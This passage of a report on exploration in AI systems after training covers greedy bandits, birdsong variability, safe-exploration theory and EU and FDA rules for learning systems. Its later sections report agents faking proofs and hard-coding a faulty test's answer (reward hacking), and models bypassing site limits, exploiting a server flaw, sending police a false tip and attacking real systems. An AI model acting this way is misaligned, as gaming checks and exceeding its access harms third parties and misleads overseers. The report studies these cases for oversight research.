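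To prevent this, engineers require "persistent excitation", meaning inputs that keep varying enough to identify the parameters. If x is the pair (u, 1), then over every stretch of some fixed length, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices xxᵀ must stay above some positive constant. That eigenvalue measures how much information the data provide about the combination of parameters they test least. It is zero if the heater always stays at 5, and positive if it alternates between 4 and 6. The variation can be nonrandom and can come from outside the controller. For example, people who keep changing the thermostat for their own comfort may provide enough.

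A shop that sets prices greedily can get stuck for the same reason. Suppose it sells 10 − p items a day at price p. The best price is then 5, which earns 25 a day. If the shop believes that it sells 16 − 4p items, it will charge 2, expecting to sell 8. It does sell 8, and earns 16 a day. Every day's sales confirm its belief, so it could update its estimates every night and still charge 2 forever. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) cites proofs that a greedy seller has a nonzero probability of settling on an "uninformative price" like this one.

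### Small variations in a mastered song

Songbirds keep learning after they have mastered a skill. A young male Bengalese finch practises until his song is almost the same every time, but small differences in pitch remain. Tumer and Brainard (2007), in *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, tested whether adult birds can use these differences to adjust their song. A computer measured the pitch of one part of the song each time the bird sang it, and played a disruptive noise when the pitch fell in a certain range. The birds quickly learned to avoid the noise by changing the pitch of that part alone.

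If a bird had sung that part identically every time, the noise would have covered every version or none, and the bird would have had no better version to repeat. The amount of variation also limits how far a bird can shift its pitch at once. According to UCSF's *Songbirds offer clues to highly practiced motor skills in humans* (2007), the researchers could push a syllable completely outside its original range, but only in small steps. If pitch follows a bell curve, half of a bird's versions are above its average, but only about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations above it. If only those rare versions escaped the noise, the bird would have little to learn from.

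UCSF reports that male birds vary their songs more when alone than when singing to a female, so the variation isn't just a limit on how precisely they can sing. Neuroscience News' *Practice Really Does Make Perfect* describes the same difference in zebra finches as one between practice and performance. *Neural circuit-wide analysis of changes to gene expression during deafening-induced birdsong destabilization* reports that forebrain circuits produce part of the variation. The birds' exploration therefore resembles action noise that can be turned down when performance matters.

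Variation in a finch's pitch also declines with age, like an annealing schedule that never reaches zero. *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics* compared finches averaging 106 days old with finches averaging 377 days old, and found that pitch varied less in the older birds.

Tumer and Brainard suggest that the variation helps birds maintain their songs as they age or recover from injury. Their experiment shows that adult birds can learn from the variation, but it is weaker evidence that songs would deteriorate without it. UCSF reports that the songs of deaf birds gradually deteriorate, so feedback certainly matters. A finch also has to maintain its song by itself, because it can't learn from another finch how its own muscles are ageing, and nobody can replace its brain with a better-trained copy.

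### Letting users supply the variety

A system with many users may get enough variety without exploring. Bastani and colleagues studied contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information about each customer before choosing an arm. Suppose each customer has a score x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Arm A's average reward is 0.8x and arm B's is 0.5x, but the agent wrongly believes that A's is 0.2x. It will give B to customers with positive scores and A to those with negative scores, because 0.2x is greater than 0.5x when x is negative. About half the customers therefore get arm A, and the agent soon corrects its mistake using their results.

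Bastani and colleagues proved that a greedy algorithm's regret can grow as slowly as that of the best exploring algorithms when there are two arms and the customers are varied enough. The customers who get each arm must differ enough to reveal all of that arm's parameters, whatever the agent currently believes. This condition closely resembles persistent excitation. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 datasets, in which a greedy algorithm outperformed a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

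The condition fails if an arm can be better or worse by the same amount for everybody. Suppose arm A's average payoff also includes a constant, and the agent underestimates that constant so badly that A looks worse than B for every customer. Nobody will get A, and the variety among customers won't help. This is common. For instance, a restaurant with a new chef may improve for all its diners at once.

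The proof also assumes that the arms stay the same. But if both arms keep getting customers, an agent that forgets old results should notice when either one changes. Bastani and colleagues mention research on pricing in which changes in demand help a greedy seller by making it change its prices.

Systems that recommend news or videos have varied users, but they also constantly get new items that have no results yet. Suppose a news site has a million visits a day, publishes 100 stories and shows each one 500 times to estimate how many people click on it. For a story that 5% of visitors click on, 500 showings give an estimate accurate to about one percentage point. The tests use 50,000 visits, or 5% of the day's total, and the site needs to repeat them tomorrow with new stories. It can skip some tests if the headline or the author already predicts a story's popularity well. A greedy system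 that starts with a low estimate for every new story would show none of the new stories.

### Exploring only after something changes

An agent could also stop exploring until it detects a change. This works well for the arm it is using. If A's average reward drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the average of the next 200 results will be nearly six standard errors below 0.6. But the agent can't detect a change in an arm it never pulls. To notice that B has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, it has to pull B occasionally. Pulling B once every 100 choices reduces its average reward by 0.001 per choice while A is better, and gives it ten new results from B within about 1,000 choices of the change.

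An agent can sometimes learn of a change without testing for it. The restaurant across the road may put up a sign about its new owner, and a programming tool's release notes may list new features. An agent that can read such notices could restart exploration only when one appears. How well this works depends on how many important changes are announced.

Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm, Greedy-First, that tests for a lack of information instead of a change in the world. It starts greedy and uses a statistical test to check whether each arm is getting a varied enough mix of customers. If one isn't, the algorithm switches to a standard method that explores. Bastani and colleagues proved that Greedy-First has the same guarantee as standard methods for any number of arms, without assuming that customers are varied enough. So a system can monitor its own data and explore only when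 the data are inadequate, at least in a fixed world.

Google's Titans design, as described in Transformer, applies a similar idea to weight changes. A small memory network updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising data, while the main model stays frozen. This lets the system learn from the data it receives, but not about an option that nobody has tried.

### Exploring before the next release

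Developers can also do the exploring themselves in a separate training run and release a frozen model. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a series of models learns this way, even if no single model does. Complaints and ratings from one version's users influence the training of the next.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe the same process less favourably in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They say current systems outsource their learning to human experts, who collect the data and rebuild the model. They also argue that a larger training set can't solve the problem, because real life always contains new cases and keeps changing.

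The delay matters more when the best action changes faster. If the best action changes about once a year and developers release a new model every month, the model will be out of date about 4% of the time. If the best action changes every week, the model will be out of date about three quarters of the time. These figures also depend on each training run discovering the change, so the developers' data or simulators have to include it.

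Shorter gaps between releases bring this arrangement close to continual learning. Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool that Behdin and colleagues describe, goes through the cycle within hours. Javed's understanding is that Cursor gathers data from many users and then makes one update. Updating the whole network on a single example can damage what it already knows (catastrophic forgetting), and large batches help to avoid this. But Javed points out that one person can't teach such a model something specific without competing with all its other users.

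A system this large can explore with little disruption to each user. If Cursor Tab showed an unusual suggestion in one of every 10,000 requests, its 400 million daily requests would allow 40,000 tests a day. A programmer who made 200 requests a day would see an unusual suggestion about once every 50 days.

### Where exploration has to continue

Some exploration has to continue for a system to do well over a long period when all of these conditions hold:

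1. An option that the system doesn't use may become better than the one it does.
2. Neither ordinary use nor any outside source would reveal this.
3. The result of a test stays true long enough to be useful.
4. The expected benefit is greater than the cost of testing, including the risk of harm that nobody can undo.

Who should explore depends mostly on who can use the result. A robot with a worn motor may have to test its own movements, because another robot's motor will have worn differently. An assistant learning one person's habits may also have to experiment, although asking the person may be easier. Either agent may be able to record what it learns in its notes without changing its weights.

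When many copies of a system face the same change, a few can test it for the rest, as in Gwern's fleet of robots. If every copy had an exploration drive, they would repeat the same tests thousands of times.

Dangerous tests should be done during training where possible. A company that wants its delivery drones to land in stronger winds can let them crash in a simulator or an empty field, then deploy a frozen version. If conditions keep changing, its developers have to keep testing, but the drones that fly over people can use what was learned in the last round of tests.

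## What exploration after training means for predictability and oversight

The proofs about annealing assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that when some mistakes are permanent, an agent that explores enough to be certain of eventually acting as well as possible will either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself.

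### An agent that must try everything

Researchers call the guarantee in question strong asymptotic optimality. An agent has it if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the agent's value approaches the best achievable from where it stands. In symbols,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1,

where h is everything that has happened so far and keeps growing. V is the future reward the agent can expect, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V* is what the best possible policy could expect from the same point.

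The guarantee does not protect an agent from falling into a pit it can't escape, because an agent in the pit still meets this standard if nothing it could do there would earn more reward.

Suppose a robot has pressed a red button 50 times and nothing has happened. A program could simulate a world that matches everything the robot has seen, except that the 51st press brings the highest possible reward forever. If the robot lives in that world and never presses the button again, it will always fall short of the best achievable value by a fixed amount. To keep the guarantee, it has to press the button again. The same argument applies after the 51st press, and to every other sequence of actions the robot keeps getting the chance to try. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

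Suppose one of those sequences has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot each time the robot tries it. The robot has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Because it never stops trying, its chance of survival falls to zero unless the opportunity stops arising. The theorem applies to every event, harmful or not. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes unreachable.

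When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost many other abilities too.

The proof relies on the "No Heaven" assumption that no sequence of actions in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that already had such rewards could ignore the red button, since even an imagined paradise would offer almost nothing more. Cohen and colleagues add that, even without this assumption, every known agent with the guarantee tries everything. A similar theorem covers agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average, including one that uses Thompson sampling.

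The result would still apply if the weights were frozen, because the policy in the theorem is a rule fixed from the beginning. The agent's behaviour changes only because that rule takes in a longer and longer history. The danger comes from exploring, whether the agent stores what it learns in its weights or in a record.

### Who needs such a guarantee

The main objection is that no useful agent needs so strong a guarantee. People who buy a delivery drone don't expect it to do as well as possible in every world a program could simulate, including the one with the magic button. Ordinary annealing doesn't meet this standard anyway. Suppose part of the world can be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that acts randomly with probability 1/t will make, on average, only one random choice at those steps in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), so it may never find out what happens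 there.

Cohen and colleagues largely accept that a sensible agent would give up the guarantee. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out forever.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that AIXI, which plans perfectly by its own beliefs, may permanently stop exploring, much as Rothschild's seller did. They call this reasonable because exploring can be fatal.

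The theorem rules out a combination that designers might otherwise hope for, in which an agent never permanently misses a better option and also stays safe in a world with permanent harms. It doesn't show that capable agents are doomed. It also sets no timetable, and people may retire a system long before exploration leads to permanent harm.

A permanent exploration drive can cause the same trouble much sooner. If a robot acts at random once in 1,000 steps, and one random action in 100 does irreversible damage, it has a 63% chance of doing such damage within 100,000 steps. An agent that explores only as a means to an end can weigh the danger and decline to explore, but only if it knows about the danger, and often it can't learn that at first hand without encountering it.

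### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor when it would otherwise explore. The mentor might be a person or an existing system that people already trust. The rest of the time, Mentee takes whichever action looks best given its current beliefs.

Mentee is more likely to hand over control to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. It measures this expected information gain by how much its beliefs about the world and the mentor's habits would change during a period of mentoring. The paper illustrates the measure with a slot machine whose chance of paying could be anything from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, the first pull should give about 0.28 bits of information. After five wins and five losses, the next pull should give 0.058 bits, and after 50 of each, 0.007 bits. Mentee considers mentoring periods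 of many lengths because some facts take many steps to discover.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor falls to zero, because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and would otherwise learn more than there was to learn. They also prove that its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and can be higher.

An approximate version of Mentee ran in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a one in five chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

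Mentee has an exploration drive in this report's sense, because it defers in order to learn, whether or not the knowledge will bring it more reward. The drive is safer than most because someone else chooses the risky actions, and it fades as the agent becomes less uncertain.

Mentee's safety depends heavily on its mentor. A surgeon is a suitable mentor for surgery, but not for flying. Mentee can also come to harm when it isn't exploring, because it may generalise badly and act confidently in the face of a danger the mentor never showed it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that its exploration is safe. As Mentee defers less often, people also see fewer of its decisions in advance.

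### What a test before release can establish

Developers usually test a system before releasing it and hope the results will hold afterwards. How well the results hold depends on what the system can retain between sessions and how much of its behaviour is random. The table compares four designs. Many products combine two or more of them.

| Design | What a test before release establishes | How to reproduce a failure | What can change afterwards |
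|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no memory between sessions | How often the system fails on inputs like those in the test | Run the same input again | The inputs |
| Fixed weights with memory | The same, for the memory as it stood in the test | Run the input with a saved copy of the memory | The inputs and the memory |
| Fixed weights with added randomness | How often each outcome occurs at that level of randomness | Reuse the recorded random numbers, or repeat until the failure recurs | The inputs and the level of randomness |
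| Changing weights | How one version behaves | Restore the weights from that moment | The inputs and the policy itself |

A system with fixed weights and no memory is the easiest to test, because every session starts from the same state. It can still explore within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Test sessions therefore need to be as long as real ones and offer the same tools. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen sessions produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below 0.3%. At a million sessions a day, there could still be almost 3,000 failures.

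Memory makes each copy of the system different. Transformer explains that Claude appears to remember its users because it stores information from their chats in a separate database, which it can consult like an attached file. Suppose an agent tries a shortcut in March, finds that it works and writes this down. In June it may take the shortcut without checking anything, and a developer who tests a copy with an empty memory won't see this. But people can read and delete notes, which they can't easily do with a belief stored in weights.

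A shared memory can also spread one agent's discovery to others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote mathematical proofs for a program to check. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. It saved the trick to its own memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

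With added randomness, a developer can predict rates but not individual actions. If a harmful action occurs in one run in 1,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing it. Without a record of the random numbers, the developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

The rate of harmful choices also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a language model chooses between a safe token and a harmful one whose score is 7 points lower. At a temperature of 1, it picks the harmful token about once in 1,100 choices. At 0.5, it does so about once in 1.2 million choices, and at 1.5, about once in 107. A customer who raises the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes this failure about ten times as common without changing the model's weights.

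When the weights keep changing, a test describes a version of the model that may no longer exist. Computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, says students learn that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", and that systems which learn after release may make earlier safety tests invalid. Transformer also points out that a model which updated on every user's feedback would be open to sabotage, and that even well-meaning users would probably eventually make it forget its initial training. That training includes whatever taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

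Finding the cause of a failure is harder too. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that when several learning systems run side by side, it can be unclear which one made the mistake. Developers can save a copy of the weights after every update, but they still have to work out which of perhaps thousands of updates contributed to the failure. Retraining in batches and testing each version before release avoids much of this difficulty, if testing keeps up with the updates.

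### The same weights in different company

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much a frozen model's behaviour can depend on what it reads. The experiments used AI coding agents, all running on released models whose weights did not change.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that treated the test's inputs as special cases. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test, while a dishonest one could write code that returned the test's wrong answer.

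When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous code and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer who tested the model only by itself would have underestimated how often it cheats after seeing an accepted cheat by a factor of 13.

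Even in teams with an empty file, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents (6%) with an empty file cheated.

Catching cheats didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the system hadn't yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it had.

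Vaid also measured how far the effect persisted when agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Short notes carried little of the effect here, but the proof-writing agents show that this isn't true of all notes.

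These agents didn't need an exploration drive to change so much. Vaid favors the explanation that the label acts as permission, and agents often said they copied because of the acceptance. Another possibility is that the file supplies a method. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, but an agent can see from a teammate's cheat what code passes. If so, once one agent finds a cheat, the others don't have to search for it, much as in Gwern's fleet of robots.

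The results differ between models. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments cover only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that other agents can drastically change an agent's behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

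### Working around a restriction

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four kinds. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form they should have left alone, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect.

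In one of them, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

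Anthropic describes most of these incidents as "persistence", meaning that a model which can't finish its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Although the models tried things on systems they didn't know, this description fits a search for means to a goal better than it fits curiosity. The false tip was different. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, so the variety in what it did came from the people who designed the exercise.

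To separate persistence from an exploration drive, researchers could give a model the same task with and without an open route to the answer, leaving the same software flaw in view both times. A model that explores only to complete the task should ignore the flaw when the open route works. A model that still probed the flaw would be showing something closer to a drive, provided it understood that the route was open and had nothing else to gain.

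An agent that explores only as a means to its goal is easier to predict than one with an exploration drive. An observer who knows its goal, its uncertainty and the time it has left can often predict when it will start and stop exploring. A drive adds a second motive, as in Byrnes's burning house, so the agent may investigate things unrelated to its task. But the incidents also show that exploring only as a means does not by itself make an agent safe. An agent has reason to test a locked door if it wants what is behind it, and the more it wants to finish its task, the more risks may look worthwhile to it.

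Developers can respond to an agent's persistence by making it acceptable for the agent to stop, or by blocking its workarounds. Removing a novelty bonus would do little to reduce the persistence. Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Laws on AI and medical devices have to deal with products that may change after an official assessment. The European Union's AI Act does this in two provisions on high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education.

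Article 15(4) of the Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a hiring tool retrains on the performance of the people it recommended. If it scores graduates of one college too low, the company will hire none of them, and the tool will never get the results that could correct it. The greedy agent that has given up on an arm is stuck in the same way. The company could correct the error by interviewing some applicants whom the tool rejected, or by using data from elsewhere. A rule against feedback loops may therefore require some exploration, or a substitute for it.

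Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that is substantially modified must go through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as a substantial modification if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. Neither provision specifies whether a frozen model that keeps adding to its own notes "continues to learn", although its behaviour may change just as much.

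According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed obligations that would have applied to high-risk systems from 2 August. Garrigues, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new timetable applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. This includes Article 15, which is in section 2. The date for Article 43 is less clear because it is in section 5. In practice, a conformity assessment under Article 43 checks a system against the requirements in section 2, so there is little to assess until those requirements apply.

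The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices through predetermined change control plans. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to approve these plans. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a company retrain software that detects strokes in brain scans to work with a new scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

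Both systems require developers to say in advance how a product will change, which suits a planned update much better than open-ended learning. A company can promise that its software will stay above a certain accuracy, but it can't list what an exploring agent will discover, because the agent explores where the answer is unknown. The practical course is to set limits on results and actions, test each new version against them, and return to the old version if the new one fails.

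### Agents that don't check

Minimizing a released system's exploration, as someone worried about unpredictable behaviour might want to do, would harm oversight, because an agent that never checks or asks will act on whatever mistaken beliefs it has. Its behaviour may still be perfectly steady. For example, if it always mistakes a customer's live database for a test copy, it will do so in every rerun, so its developers will be able to reproduce the failure but not to prevent it from happening the first time.

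Calculating the value of information shows when an agent should ask before acting. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a database is a test copy it has permission to delete. Deleting a test copy gains 1 point, deleting a live database loses 100, and asking the owner first loses 0.1. If the agent deletes the database without asking, it loses 4.05 points on average. If it asks, and deletes only with the owner's agreement, it gains 0.85 on average. Asking is better until the agent is more than 99.9% sure.

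An overconfident agent that is 99.95% sure when it should be only 95% sure will wrongly go ahead, expecting to gain about 0.95 points. This is one reason to worry about Jin and colleagues' finding that ordinary reinforcement learning can make language models more confident in their wrong answers. Such an agent needs a better estimate of its own uncertainty, not a stronger preference for novelty.

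People can also learn from an agent's questions where it is unsure. When Mentee hands over control, its mentor learns that the situation is unfamiliar and can prevent a mistake. An agent that guesses silently gives no warning. But questions take up people's time, and an owner who gets 100 trivial requests a day may start approving them without reading them. A useful agent asks mainly when the answer could change what it does and a mistake would be serious.

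Exploring by looking something up or asking a person rarely damages anything, but trying an unknown command on a live server might. Cohen and colleagues list ways for an agent to explore more safely: it can practise in a simulator, restrict itself to actions it can probably undo, or ask for help when its situation is unlike any it knows. A designer can therefore encourage an agent to check its beliefs while forbidding it to experiment on other people's systems.

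Some of Anthropic's security tests show how a mistaken belief can lead to harm. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Models that were supposed to attack practice targets gained unauthorised access to real systems. Some of this might not have happened if the models had first confirmed which systems belonged to the exercise, though nobody has tested that directly.

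Checking makes an agent safer only if the agent acts on what it finds, and more information would not have been enough in every case. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. In other cases, models tried to stop the task.
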